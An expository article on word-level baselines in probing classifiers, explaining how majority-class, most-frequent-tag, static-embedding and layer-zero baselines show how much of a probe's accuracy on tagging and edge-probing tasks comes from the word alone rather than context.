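# Lexical and input-layer baselines in probing: how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the word itself

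## Words, contexts and what a probe measures

A language model converts text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and computes its predictions from them. Nobody assigned a meaning to the individual numbers, so researchers often study the vectors indirectly, by probing. They run sentences through a trained model, collect the vector it produces for each word, and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the word from that vector alone. Linguists have usually annotated this property by hand, such as whether the word is a noun or a verb. If the probe predicts well on new sentences, researchers take this as a sign that the vectors carry information about the property.

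Many of these properties are easy to guess from the word alone. A list of each word's usual part of speech would get most of the same words right as a probe with 97% accuracy, so that accuracy is not strong evidence by itself about how a model represents grammar. Researchers therefore train a second probe, called a lexical baseline, on vectors that contain nothing about the surrounding sentence. Comparing the two scores is the field's main way of working out how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the word and how much from its context.

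### Types, tokens and their vectors

A word type is a distinct word form, and a token is one occurrence of it in a text, so "the dog chased the cat" has five tokens but four types.

A static embedding is one fixed vector per word type, whatever the sentence, so the noun "love" and the verb "love" share a vector. The best-known methods, word2vec, GloVe and fastText, learn these vectors from large unlabelled corpora and give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Static embeddings were also among the first representations to be probed. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces probing to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on such embeddings. Static embeddings became a baseline later, when there were more elaborate representations to compare them with.

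A contextual representation is a vector for a token that depends on the whole input. Two models from 2018, ELMo and BERT, made such vectors popular. Both start from context-independent vectors, known as layer zero. ELMo builds a word's layer-zero vector from its characters. BERT looks up a stored vector for each word or piece of a word and adds one that marks its position, so two occurrences of "love" may have slightly different layer-zero vectors, but neither vector reflects the neighbouring words.

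The layers above do the mixing. ELMo uses recurrent networks, which pass along the sentence one word at a time. BERT is a transformer, and its layers use self-attention, which Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, set out as follows. From each token's current vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all tokens, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. The output for that token is the weighted sum of all the values:

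Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of the whole sentence and d is the length of a query vector. The layer adds this output to the vector that was already there and runs the sum through a further small network. After one such layer the vector for "love" in "greed can blind love" already contains something of "blind" and "greed", and the smaller version of BERT has twelve layers.

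In GPT-style models, a word's vector depends only on that word and the words before it, so in "love is blind" the vector for "love" cannot reflect "is blind" at any layer.

### How researchers train and score a probe

In Belinkov's notation, a model f produces the vector f_l(x) for input x at layer l, and a probe g maps that vector to a label z. The model stays frozen, so training changes only the probe's weights. The simplest probe is linear and computes softmax(Ah + b), where h is the vector f_l(x), A is a matrix with one row per label, and b adds a constant for each label. The softmax turns the scores Ah + b into probabilities, and training adjusts A and b to give the annotated labels high probability.

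Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes of this sort on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated corpus of English with 45 part-of-speech tags. They also tried probes with one or two hidden layers, which can pick up patterns that a linear probe cannot. Researchers disagree about which to prefer, since linear probes show what is easy to extract but may miss information that a larger probe would find.

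Accuracy is the share of test items for which the probe's label matches the annotation. It suits tasks where every token has exactly one label. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What Do You Learn from Context?*, wanted a single measure for eight tasks, including one in which an item can carry several labels at once. They treated each possible label as a separate yes-or-no decision and reported F1, which combines precision P (the share of the probe's labels that are correct) with recall R (the share of correct labels that the probe finds):

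F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

They micro-averaged F1, pooling the decisions for all labels before computing precision and recall. When a probe gives each token exactly one label, micro-averaged F1 equals accuracy.

A probe's score is an average over tokens, not word types. A few very common words therefore make up a large share of the test items, and if those words are easy, the score can be high even when the probe does poorly on harder ones.

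### Three tasks on one sentence

Part-of-speech tagging assigns each token a word class. In a dependency analysis, every word in a sentence except one attaches to another word, its head, and dependency labelling names the relation between the two. Semantic role labelling identifies who did what to whom by naming the part that a given argument of a predicate (usually a verb) plays. In Tenney and colleagues' example, "Mary pushed John", Mary is the agent and John is the patient. The table shows all three tasks for "greed can blind love".

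| Word | Part of speech | Relation to its head | Semantic role |
|---|---|---|---|
| greed | noun | nominal subject of "blind" | agent, the thing that blinds |
| can | auxiliary verb | auxiliary of "blind" | modifier |
| blind | verb | none (the root of the sentence) | the predicate itself |
| love | noun | direct object of "blind" | patient, the thing blinded |

In the probing versions of dependency and role labelling, the probe receives two words or phrases that are already known to be linked and only has to label the link. Its scores are therefore not comparable with those of a full parser, which must also find the links. The probe can also use the second word to predict the label.

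Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, compare "greed can blind love" with "love is blind". "Love" is a noun in both sentences, but it is the direct object in the first and the subject in the second. A static vector for "love" is the same in both sentences, so it cannot distinguish the two roles.

Adding the head does not help here. Universal Dependencies, the annotation scheme that Pimentel and colleagues used, attaches "love" to "blind" in both sentences, because it treats "blind" rather than "is" as the core of "love is blind". A probe on static embeddings therefore receives the same pair of vectors for both sentences and must give them the same label, although the correct labels differ. The same problem arises in part-of-speech tagging, because "blind" is an adjective in "love is blind" and a verb in the other sentence. It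 also arises for semantic roles. Swapping the nouns in the other sentence gives "love can blind greed", which has the same four word types, but "love" is now the agent instead of the patient.

The word "the" is tagged as a determiner in every sentence, and its relation to its head is nearly always the same. Its static vector therefore gives a probe all the information it needs, and a vector that also summarised the sentence could not improve the prediction.

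### How far the word alone goes

Most words fall somewhere between "the" and "blind". Many word types have only one possible tag. Others have several but usually take one of them, so a probe that always picks that tag is right for most of their occurrences. Pimentel and colleagues write that words "are not very ambiguous with respect to part of speech", which practitioners had known for years.

For the other two tasks, the word is a weaker but still useful guide. A determiner cannot be a subject. A noun whose head is a verb is probably that verb's subject or object, so the probe mostly has to choose between two labels. In "Mary pushed the cart", the nouns are nearly enough to identify the roles, since people push carts far more often than carts push people, but in "Mary pushed John" either person could be the one pushing.

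Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, used linear probes to compare contextual and static word vectors. On Penn Treebank part-of-speech tags, a probe on the best layer of ELMo reached 97.26% accuracy. The same kind of probe on GloVe vectors, which have no access to the sentence, reached 90.49%. The ELMo probe does not necessarily get its first 90 points from the word alone, as the GloVe probe does, but its overall accuracy does not rule this out.

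The 6.8-point gap is only about 7% of the contextual probe's accuracy, which makes context look minor, but it is 71% of the GloVe probe's error rate (the relative error reduction), which makes context look important. On dependency labels for the same corpus, the GloVe probe reached 77.54% and the best ELMo layer 96.13%, so context added much more accuracy there.

GloVe and ELMo come from different training texts and methods, so part of the gap might reflect those differences rather than context. Comparing a model with its own layer zero avoids this problem. For the smaller BERT, Liu and colleagues found a similar result, with accuracy on Penn Treebank tags of 89.99% at layer zero and 96.95% at the best layer.

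So a probing score means little until there is a second number beside it. Belinkov imagines an experiment that ends with a score of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Researchers have used several word-level baselines to answer this:

- The majority-class baseline ignores even the word and always predicts the most common label in the training data.
- The most-frequent-tag baseline looks up each word type and predicts the label that it carried most often in the training data.
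- A static-embedding baseline trains the same probe on vectors such as GloVe or fastText.
- A layer-zero baseline trains it on the model's own input vectors.
- A one-hot baseline, which Pimentel and colleagues used alongside fastText, gives the probe a code that identifies the word type and carries no information about its similarity to other words.

Lexical baselines in the strict sense are built on static embeddings or layer zero. Tenney and colleagues made them a standard part of edge probing, their name for labelling words, phrases and the links between them with one common probe. Some studies also compare against a model with random weights, but this control does not isolate the word, because a random network still mixes neighbouring words into each vector.

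### Why the word survives inside a contextual vector

Upper layers contain information about the input word as well as its context, because each transformer layer adds its output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. A probe on layer zero and a probe on an upper layer therefore do not measure separate things.

Brunner and colleagues measured both how much BERT mixes context into each token's vector and how much of the original word survives. To measure the mixing, they estimated each input word's influence on a vector by computing how much the vector changes when that input changes slightly. After the first layer, a token's own input accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total influence. After the last layer it accounted for 10.7%, and for about 30% of tokens another word had become the largest single contributor.

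To test whether words stay recognisable through the layers, they trained a linear map from the vectors at each layer back to the input vectors, and checked whether the nearest input vector was the right one. At the last layer, it was for 93% of tokens. The test was fairly easy, since the only other candidates were the rest of the tokens in the same sentence, 58 on average, and the input vectors also included position. But the result suggests that a word can stay recognisable with only a small share of the influence on its vector.

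Hewitt and Liang provide a harder test, although they designed it for another purpose. They gave every word type a random tag, so that "love" might always be tagged as a preposition, and trained probes to predict these tags from ELMo's contextual vectors. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognise the word type from the vector and memorise its tag. A linear probe on ELMo's first contextual layer reached 71.2%, and a probe with one hidden layer reached 92.8%. Probes can therefore recover word identity from contextual vectors across a whole vocabulary, and a larger probe does so more readily.

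Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two tokens in different contexts ever receive exactly the same vector. If so, some function maps each contextual vector back to its word type, and a static embedding can never contain more information about a label than the contextual vector does. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved a version of this assumption for left-to-right transformers. They showed that with random initial weights and ordinary training, two different inputs give different vectors at the last token with probability one. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two inputs with the same vector.

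The proof shows only that the information is present, not that a small probe with limited training data can extract it. The measurements on BERT and ELMo are better evidence on that question.

A probe on a contextual vector can therefore use the word, the context, or both, and its accuracy alone is not enough to tell how much comes from each. Hewitt and Liang found an example in ELMo's two contextual layers. Linear probes tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from the first layer (97.2%) than from the second (96.6%), which would normally suggest that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But on the random tags, the first layer's lead was about six points. They suggested that the probes were using word identity as a feature, and that this feature was easier to extract from the first layer. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it.

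The same mixture makes baseline subtraction harder to interpret. A deep layer may lose some information about the word while gaining information about the sentence, and the difference between the two accuracies shows only the net change. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by giving the probe the baseline vector and the contextual vector together. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses the baseline as a floor and adds a ceiling based on how well the full input could predict the label.

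## Majority-class and most-frequent-tag baselines, up to 2018

Researchers build the two oldest baselines by counting labels in the annotated training data, without a language model or a probe. Computational linguists were using the better one, the most-frequent-tag baseline, long before anyone probed a neural network.

### How the counting works

Let C(t) be the number of training tokens with label t, and C(w, t) the number of times that word type w carries label t. The majority-class baseline gives every test token the same label, the one with the highest count overall:

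prediction = argmax_t C(t)

The most-frequent-tag baseline makes a separate choice for each word type:

prediction(w) = argmax_t C(w, t)

One pass through the training data gives all the counts, and the program stores each word type's most common label in a lookup table.

The standard textbook *Foundations of Statistical Natural Language Processing* (Manning and Schütze, 1999) gives simplified counts from the Brown corpus, an early tagged collection of American English.

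| Word type | Times a noun | Times a verb | Entry in the lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| move | 36 | 133 | verb |
| president | 382 | 0 | noun |
| progress | 108 | 4 | noun |
| All three | 526 | 137 | |

On these same 663 tokens, the majority-class baseline labels every token a noun and gets 526 right, or 79.3%. The lookup table gets 133 + 382 + 108 = 623 right, or 94.0%. Of its 40 errors, 36 are the noun "move", as in "the president is on the move". Counting more text would not fix these, because "move" is a verb most of the time. The majority-class baseline scores unusually high here because two of the three words are nearly always nouns. It scores far lower on ordinary text with dozens of tags, where no single tag covers more than a modest share of the tokens.

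Words that never occur in the training data have no entry in the table. The usual remedy is to give them the most common label overall, which in this example is noun. That would be right for "fenestration" and wrong for "fenestrates". Manning and Schütze consider unknown words a major problem for taggers, and write that differences in accuracy across corpora often result mainly from how many unknown words each contains. They describe a 1993 tagger by Weischedel and colleagues that used capital letters, hyphens and word endings to cut the error rate on unknown words from more than 40% to less than 20%. The lookup table does not use spelling, so it misses some of the information in a word's form.

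### Right nine times in ten

Manning and Schütze describe a 1971 tagger by Greene and Rubin that relied on common tag sequences rather than word counts (for instance, an article and an adjective usually come before a noun). It tagged only 77% of words correctly, which made the problem look hard. One reason for the low accuracy is that almost any English noun can be used as a verb, as in "you flour the pan", so a list of each word's possible tags rules out very little.

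How often a word takes each tag is much more informative than which tags it can take, since "flour" can be a verb but is usually a noun. Manning and Schütze credit Charniak and colleagues (1993) with showing that a "dumb" tagger, which gives each word its most common tag, is right 90% of the time, but add that Atwell had noted the method's general effectiveness in 1987. Later studies adopted the dumb tagger as their baseline.

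Charniak's group also built taggers that used context. *Equations for Part-of-Speech Tagging* (Charniak, Hendrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports that the best of them reached 96.45% accuracy on unused text from the Brown corpus, with 181 tags. Context added roughly six points over the word alone, close to the 6.8 points that separated GloVe from ELMo in Liu and colleagues' probes a quarter of a century later. The tag sets and corpora differ, so the similarity is only suggestive, but it would be surprising if a probe on any model gained much more than this over the word alone on English part-of-speech tags.

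### Early probes of translation models

Some of the first probes of contextual vectors used neural machine translation systems, in which an encoder turns the source sentence into vectors and a decoder produces the translation from them. Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, used an encoder's vectors to predict syntactic properties of the English source. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, extended the approach to languages with richer word forms, including Arabic, German and Czech. They trained translation systems on transcripts of TED talks and probed them for part of speech with a one-hidden-layer classifier.

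They found that passing word vectors through the encoder generally improved tagging over using the word vectors directly (layer zero), and that the first encoder layer was better than the second. But according to *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), a follow-up by largely the same group, the counting baseline in both papers was the majority class. A probe that had learned only each word's most frequent tag would easily beat that baseline.

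The follow-up instead used the most-frequent-tag baseline, with the overall majority tag for unseen words. This baseline reached 91.95% on parts of speech and 82.00% on semantic tags, which label words by the kind of meaning they contribute. Probes on layer zero did worse than the baseline. On parts of speech, probes on the upper layers only matched it, though the same scores would have looked like a clear success against the majority class.

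A probe on word vectors can lose to a most-frequent-tag table, even though both have access to the same word. One plausible reason is that the probe must learn each word's usual tag by gradual training on vectors built for another purpose, and it has few examples of rare words. A translation system also has a limited vocabulary and typically uses a single vector for every word outside it, whereas a table can have an entry for any word in the training data.

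Belinkov and colleagues' 2017 experiments also show how much spelling matters. They compared encoders that look up a vector for each whole word with encoders that build the vector from the word's characters. In an Arabic-to-Hebrew translation system, the character-based vectors improved part-of-speech accuracy on Arabic by 14.3 points overall and by 37.6 points on words missing from the training data. Arabic writes the definite article as a prefix, "Al-", so a word's first letters can reveal part of its tag. Both encoders had the whole sentence, so the improvement came mostly from the word itself, but a lookup table would have missed it.

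### Zhang and Bowman's comparison

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, used the most-frequent-tag baseline more systematically. They mainly asked which training task produces vectors with the most grammatical information. They compared LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, trained on four tasks: translating into German, predicting the next word (language modelling), predicting neighbouring sentences (skip-thought), and reproducing the input (autoencoding). They drew the training text for every task from the same corpora and varied its amount from 1 million to 63 million sentences.

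Their probes, with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, predicted one of two kinds of label from the frozen models' vectors:

- The 45 part-of-speech tags of the Penn Treebank, on its Wall Street Journal text.
- Supertags from CCGbank, a version of the same text annotated with combinatory categorial grammar (CCG). There are 1,327 of these.

A supertag specifies which phrases a word combines with, on which side, and what the result is. In the example sentence "Soon she was running the office", the supertag of "running" is (S\NP)/NP, which means that the word takes a noun phrase on its right ("the office"), then another on its left, and yields a sentence. In "she was running", which has no object, the supertag would be S\NP. The part-of-speech tag is present participle in both cases.

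Zhang and Bowman tested how the results depend on the amount of annotation by training the classifiers on all the labelled sentences, on a 10% sample, and on a 1% sample. For the baseline, they recounted the tags in each sample. They also restricted the lookup table to the models' vocabulary of 50,000 words and merged all other words into one "unknown" entry, so that the table would not benefit from a larger vocabulary than the models had.

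The table below gives accuracy for the baseline and three sets of vectors. The trained model is a bidirectional language model, which combines a left-to-right LSTM with a right-to-left one. It is the smallest of those trained, on 1 million sentences. The untrained vectors are the first of two random sets.

| | Tags, 1% of labels | Tags, 10% | Tags, 100% | Supertags, 1% | Supertags, 10% | Supertags, 100% |
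|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-frequent-tag baseline | 81.8 | 88.6 | 89.9 | 62.3 | 68.3 | 71.6 |
| Layer zero, untrained | 79.1 | 88.3 | 90.2 | 59.3 | 68.3 | 71.6 |
| Layer zero, language model | 89.0 | 89.7 | 90.2 | 67.1 | 70.1 | 71.6 |
| Top layer, language model | 93.5 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 82.8 | 89.4 | 92.5 |

In the 10% columns, the counting baseline gets 88.6% on tags and a probe on untrained word vectors gets 88.3%. On supertags, both get 68.3%. We should expect the scores to be this close because an untrained layer zero assigns each word type a fixed random vector, and the vectors of two words with similar grammar are no more alike than those of any other two words. The probe can only memorise which labels go with which vector.

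The mathematics of training makes it memorise the most common one. Probes usually minimise cross-entropy, and the part of this loss that comes from word type w is

−Σ_t C(w, t) log p(t | w)

where p(t | w) is the probability that the probe gives to label t for that word. If the probe is flexible enough to choose these probabilities freely, the loss is smallest when p(t | w) = C(w, t) / C(w), where C(w) is the total count of w. In the Brown counts, the probe would give "move" a probability of 0.79 for verb and 0.21 for noun. Its prediction is the label with the highest probability, so it picks verb, exactly as the lookup table does. A real probe only approximates this, but with a reasonable amount of data it comes within a few tenths of a point.

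Training the language model slightly raises the probe's accuracy at layer zero, to 89.7% on tags and 70.1% on supertags. This is probably because words that behave similarly get similar vectors in training, so the probe can guess well about words that are rare or missing in the labelled sample.

The top layer gains much more, reaching 95.5% on tags, 5.8 points above the same model's layer zero, and 89.4% on supertags, 19.3 points above it. Measured in points, context adds more than three times as much accuracy for supertags as for tags. The contrast is smaller in relative terms, since the top layer removes 56% of layer zero's errors on tags and 65% on supertags. The two tasks differ mainly in how many errors the word alone leaves, about 10 per 100 tokens for tags and about 30 for supertags.

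With 10% of the labels, the top layer of a forward language model, which reads only from left to right and was trained on the same million sentences, reached 93.2% on tags and 80.8% on supertags. Including the right-hand context added 2.3 points on tags and 8.6 on supertags. The larger gain on supertags makes sense because the supertag of a word like "running" depends on whether an object follows.

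A model that reads the whole sentence can still score below a lookup table of each word's most frequent tag. With 10% of the labels, the top layer of the autoencoder trained on 1 million sentences without attention (the mechanism that lets a decoder use each source word's vector directly) scored 71.2% on tags, 17 points below the table. Its layer zero matched the table at 88.6%, so the upper layers made the word's usual tag harder to recover and did not make up for it with context. On supertags, the same top layer scored slightly higher than the table (71.8% against 68.3%), which is consistent with context mattering more there.

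Zhang and Bowman concluded that language modelling was the best of the four tasks. The bidirectional model trained on 1 million sentences outperformed translation encoders trained on 5 million and skip-thought encoders trained on 63 million. With 5 million training sentences and all the labels, the language model's top layer reached 96.6% on tags and the translation encoder's (with attention) reached 96.0%. This 0.6-point gap is small in raw accuracy, but it is about a tenth of the language model's 6.7-point gain over the baseline. They plotted some of their results as points above the baseline for this sort of comparison. The study also includes a separate kind of baseline, the upper layers of untrained encoders, and a test of how well each layer preserves the identity of neighbouring words.

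### Why the baseline needs the same training data

The most-frequent-tag baseline improves with more labelled data. On supertags it rises from 62.3% with 1% of the labels to 68.3% with 10% and 71.6% with all of them. On tags it goes from 81.8% to 88.6% and then 89.9%.

A larger sample helps for two reasons. It contains more word types, so fewer test tokens fall back on a default guess, and its counts are more reliable for the words it does contain. If "progress" occurs once in the sample and happens to be a verb there, the table will mislabel it nearly every time. One percent of the Penn Treebank's training sentences is only about 400 sentences, so many words will occur too rarely for reliable counts. Supertags probably need more data than tags because a word's occurrences are spread over more labels, so it takes more occurrences to establish the most common one. Most of the improvement on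 tags comes between 1% and 10%, while supertags still gain 3.3 points after that.

Comparing a probe with a baseline built from a different amount of labelled data can therefore mislead in either direction. With 10% of the labels, the language model's layer zero scores 70.1% on supertags, which is 1.8 points above the baseline from the same sample but 1.5 points below the baseline from the full data (71.6%). Conversely, a probe on random word vectors trained with all the labels (71.6%) would appear to beat the baseline from the 10% sample by 3.3 points, although random vectors contain no grammatical information.

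Zhang and Bowman call the most-frequent-tag baseline an upper bound on what a probe can achieve from the embedding layer. Even with equal training sets, this is close to true only when labels are plentiful. All three word-only scores in the 100% columns agree to within 0.3 points. With 1% of the labels, however, layer zero of the language model reaches 89.0% on tags, 7.2 points above the lookup table, while untrained layer zero falls 2.7 points below it. The true ceiling for any method that uses only the word type would be a table built from the test text's own counts, and a table built from a small training sample estimates that ceiling poorly.

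This affects how much of the accuracy is attributed to context. With 1% of the labels, the language model's top layer beats the counting baseline by 11.7 points on tags, but 7.2 of those points are already present at layer zero and only 4.5 come from the layers above, so context does not explain the whole margin. With all the labels, the margin is 6.5 points, and 6.2 of them come from the layers above layer zero.

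*On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019) used the most-frequent-tag baseline, which it called "local majority", and found that probes on the translation models always outperformed it. The paper takes this as evidence that the vectors contain non-trivial information about morphology, which seems right. But a probe can beat the baseline by using a word's spelling or its similarity to other words, so the result does not show that the extra information comes from the sentence.

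## Lexical baselines in edge probing, 2018 to 2019

A lookup table of usual labels suits tasks that label single words. It works less well for tasks that label phrases, or the link between two phrases, because many test phrases never occur in the training data. Tenney and colleagues wanted one method for both kinds of task. Their lexical baselines use the same probe, training data and scoring as the full contextual vectors, so any difference in score comes from the vectors. How much of that difference reflects context depends on which context-independent vectors the researchers choose and what else they give the probe.

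### How edge probing works

Tenney and colleagues treat every annotation as a labelled edge, which consists of one or two spans (runs of neighbouring tokens) and a set of labels. Part-of-speech tagging uses one span, containing a single token. Dependency labelling uses two, a word and its head. Semantic role labelling uses a predicate and a whole argument, so for "eat strawberry ice cream" the probe receives "eat" and "strawberry ice cream" and should label the ice cream as the thing eaten.

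The suite has five more tasks:

- Constituent labelling names the type of a phrase. "Is a global brand" is a verb phrase.
- Entity labelling names the kind of thing that a phrase refers to. "Disney" is an organisation.
- Coreference asks whether two phrases refer to the same thing. An extra, harder set uses Winograd sentences such as "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", where grammar does not settle who "they" are.
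- Semantic proto-role labelling lists properties of an argument, such as whether Mary is aware of pushing John. One argument can have several properties. There are two datasets, SPR1 and SPR2.
- Relation classification names the real-world relation between two things in a sentence, such as cause and effect between a burst pipe and water pressure.

The spans are "gold", meaning that they come from the human annotation. The probe works in four steps.

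1. It projects each token's vector e down to 256 numbers, u = Ae + b. The original vectors have between 300 and 2,048 numbers, so this brings them to a common length. The probe learns a separate A and b for each of the two spans.
2. It pools the tokens of a span into one vector, r = Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ. The weights aᵢ = softmax(w · u)ᵢ sum to one over the span, and the probe learns w, which determines how much each word counts.
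3. It joins the vectors of the two spans and passes them through a network with two layers.
4. It applies a sigmoid function to the outputs, which gives each label its own probability between 0 and 1.

Because these probabilities are independent, Tenney and colleagues could also score groups of labels separately. They stopped training when the score on held-out data no longer improved and reported micro-averaged F1 on the test set.

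The pooling in step 2 uses only the vectors inside the span. Any information the probe has about the rest of the sentence must therefore come from those vectors, and context-independent vectors contain no such information.

### A baseline for each model

Tenney and colleagues paired each model with the context-independent vectors most closely related to it.

| Model | Training task | Lexical baseline | Full representation |
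|---|---|---|---|
| CoVe | Translating English into German | GloVe vectors, which are CoVe's own input | GloVe vector joined to the top layer's output |
| ELMo | Predicting the next and the previous word | Layer zero, computed from the word's characters | Weighted sum of layer zero and two recurrent layers |
| GPT | Predicting the next word | Embeddings of subwords (words or pieces of words) | Embeddings joined to the top layer, or a weighted sum of all layers |
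| BERT | Filling in hidden words and recognising consecutive sentences | Embeddings of subwords | The same two options as for GPT |

For ELMo, the weighted sum is

e = γ(s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂)

where h₀ is the layer-zero vector, h₁ and h₂ come from the recurrent layers, and the probe learns the scale γ and the weights s for each task.

Every full representation contains the lexical baseline, either as a separate part of the vector or as one term in the sum. Unlike a probe on an upper layer alone, a probe on the full representation can always use layer zero, so a gain near zero over the baseline suggests that the upper layers added nothing the probe could use. However, the full representation's score does not describe any particular layer.

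The full score also depends on how the layers are combined. On constituents, the 24-layer BERT-large has a lexical baseline of 69.0. Joining the top layer to the embeddings gives 80.1 and a weighted sum of the layers gives 87.0, so context appears to add either 11.1 or 18.0 points. Tenney and colleagues attribute the weighted sum's advantage to the middle layers, which seem to contain the most relevant information. Their follow-up, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), used the learned weights to study which layers of BERT matter for each task.

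### Scores with and without context

The table gives F1 for ELMo and for BERT-large with the weighted sum.

| Task | ELMo, lexical | ELMo, full | BERT-large, lexical | BERT-large, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | 69.1 | 84.6 | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | 80.4 | 93.9 | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Entities | 92.0 | 95.6 | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Semantic roles, all | 74.1 | 90.1 | 76.5 | 92.3 |
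| Semantic roles, core only | 73.6 | 92.6 | 76.3 | 94.6 |
| Semantic roles, non-core only | 75.4 | 84.1 | 76.9 | 86.9 |
| Coreference, OntoNotes corpus | 75.3 | 84.0 | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Coreference, Winograd | 54.3 | 53.5 | 53.0 | 61.4 |
| Proto-roles, SPR1 | 80.1 | 84.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Proto-roles, SPR2 | 82.1 | 83.1 | 81.6 | 84.1 |
| Relations | 55.7 | 77.8 | 56.2 | 82.4 |

For ELMo, the lexical baseline reaches at least 70% of the full score on every task, although random guessing would also get some labels right.

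Semantic roles divide into core roles, which are the numbered arguments of a predicate, such as the agent and the patient, and non-core roles, such as purpose, cause and negation. ELMo's lexical baseline scores about the same on both (73.6 and 75.4), but context adds 19.0 points on core roles and only 8.8 on non-core ones. Tenney and colleagues note that core roles are closely tied to syntax.

On proto-roles, ELMo scores 4.7 points above its lexical baseline on SPR1 and 1.0 above it on SPR2, with a 95% confidence interval of about one point either way on each score. On Winograd sentences it scores 0.8 points below the baseline, but the interval there is about three points and the test set has only 379 items, so both probes probably do little better than chance. BERT-large scores 61.4, but its five runs ranged from the mid-50s to the high 60s, so its apparent improvement is uncertain.

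### Points gained and errors removed

The relative error reduction divides the gain by the baseline's distance from a perfect score:

relative error reduction = (full − lexical) / (100 − lexical)

For ELMo on part-of-speech tagging, the lexical probe scores 90.4 and the full probe 96.7, so the full probe removes (96.7 − 90.4) / (100 − 90.4) = 66% of the lexical probe's errors. In a test set of about 212,000 tokens, the lexical probe mislabels roughly 20,000 and the full probe roughly 7,000.

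The next table applies the same formula to all the tasks, ordered by ELMo's gain in points.

| Task | ELMo, points gained | ELMo, errors removed | BERT-large, points gained | BERT-large, errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 22.1 | 50% | 26.2 | 60% |
| Semantic roles, all | 16.0 | 62% | 15.8 | 67% |
| Constituents | 15.4 | 50% | 18.0 | 58% |
| Dependencies | 13.6 | 69% | 15.2 | 77% |
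| Coreference, OntoNotes corpus | 8.7 | 35% | 15.7 | 65% |
| Part of speech | 6.3 | 66% | 8.8 | 74% |
| Proto-roles, SPR1 | 4.7 | 24% | 6.2 | 30% |
| Entities | 3.5 | 44% | 4.7 | 57% |
| Proto-roles, SPR2 | 1.0 | 6% | 2.5 | 14% |
| Coreference, Winograd | −0.8 | −2% | 8.4 | 18% |

Part of speech ranks sixth of the ten tasks by points gained and second by share of errors removed. Under the second measure, relations drop from first to a tie with constituents, and dependencies rise from fourth to first. The point gain measures how much of the total score depends on context, while the error reduction measures how well context resolves the cases that the word alone does not.

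The error reduction formula assumes that a score of 100 is attainable, which is doubtful wherever annotators disagree about the right label. Error reduction is also sensitive to noise when the baseline is strong. A half-point change in ELMo's full score would change its error reduction by about six percentage points on entities, but only about one on relations.

### GloVe or the model's own input layer

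The lexical baselines differ a good deal. On parts of speech, GloVe scores 85.7, the embeddings of GPT and the two BERT models score between 88.1 and 88.4, and ELMo's layer zero scores 90.4. If Tenney and colleagues had compared ELMo with GloVe instead of with its own layer zero, context would have appeared to add 11.0 points instead of 6.3, and to remove 77% of the errors instead of 66%. On semantic roles, where GloVe scores 59.7 and ELMo's layer zero scores 74.1, ELMo's gain would have been 30.4 points instead of 16.0.

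GloVe had far more training data than ELMo, with 840 billion tokens of web text compared to about 800 million tokens, mostly newswire. Tenney and colleagues suggest that character-based and subword vectors handle word forms better. If so, part of the extra gain over GloVe comes from spelling rather than sentence context.

Averaged over the tasks, ELMo's full score is 84.4 and CoVe's is 78.1, a lead of 6.3 points. Their lexical baselines average 75.4 and 69.1, also 6.3 points apart. So on average, ELMo's entire lead is present before either model has processed any context. On dependencies, however, ELMo gains 13.6 points over its baseline and CoVe gains 8.6.

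Liu and colleagues used GloVe as the baseline for every model, with linear probes on a broader suite of seventeen tasks. On the ten scores they compared with earlier published results, GloVe averaged 59.94, the best layers of ELMo averaged 81.58, and the best layers of BERT-large averaged 85.07. They also reported the score of every layer, so GloVe can be compared with each model's own layer zero.

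| Task | GloVe | ELMo, layer zero | ELMo, best layer | BERT-base, layer zero | BERT-base, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, web text | 83.93 | 89.71 | 95.61 | 86.77 | 95.21 |
| CCG supertags | 71.58 | 73.43 | 93.31 | 71.45 | 93.67 |
| Dependency labels, web text | 72.74 | 78.52 | 93.01 | 79.15 | 93.39 |
| Whether two words are linked | 74.14 | 78.27 | 89.04 | 83.00 | 88.76 |
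| Named entity recognition | 53.22 | 64.39 | 82.85 | 53.50 | 82.71 |
| Roles of prepositions | 40.79 | 41.45 | 75.44 | 42.11 | 79.61 |

On parts of speech in web text, ELMo's best layer gains 11.7 points over GloVe but only 5.9 over its own layer zero, so context appears to contribute about twice as much when GloVe is the baseline. On supertags, the three word-level scores are within two points of each other, and GloVe's 71.58% almost equals the 71.6% that Zhang and Bowman's lookup table reached on the same corpus. A supertag depends heavily on the surrounding words, so a better word vector makes little difference.

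Liu and colleagues took their dependency labels from the same web corpus that Tenney and colleagues used. The score of Liu and colleagues' linear probe rises from 78.52% at ELMo's layer zero to 93.01% at its best layer, while that of Tenney and colleagues' larger edge probe rises from 80.4 to 93.9. So the gain on this task does not depend much on the size of the probe.

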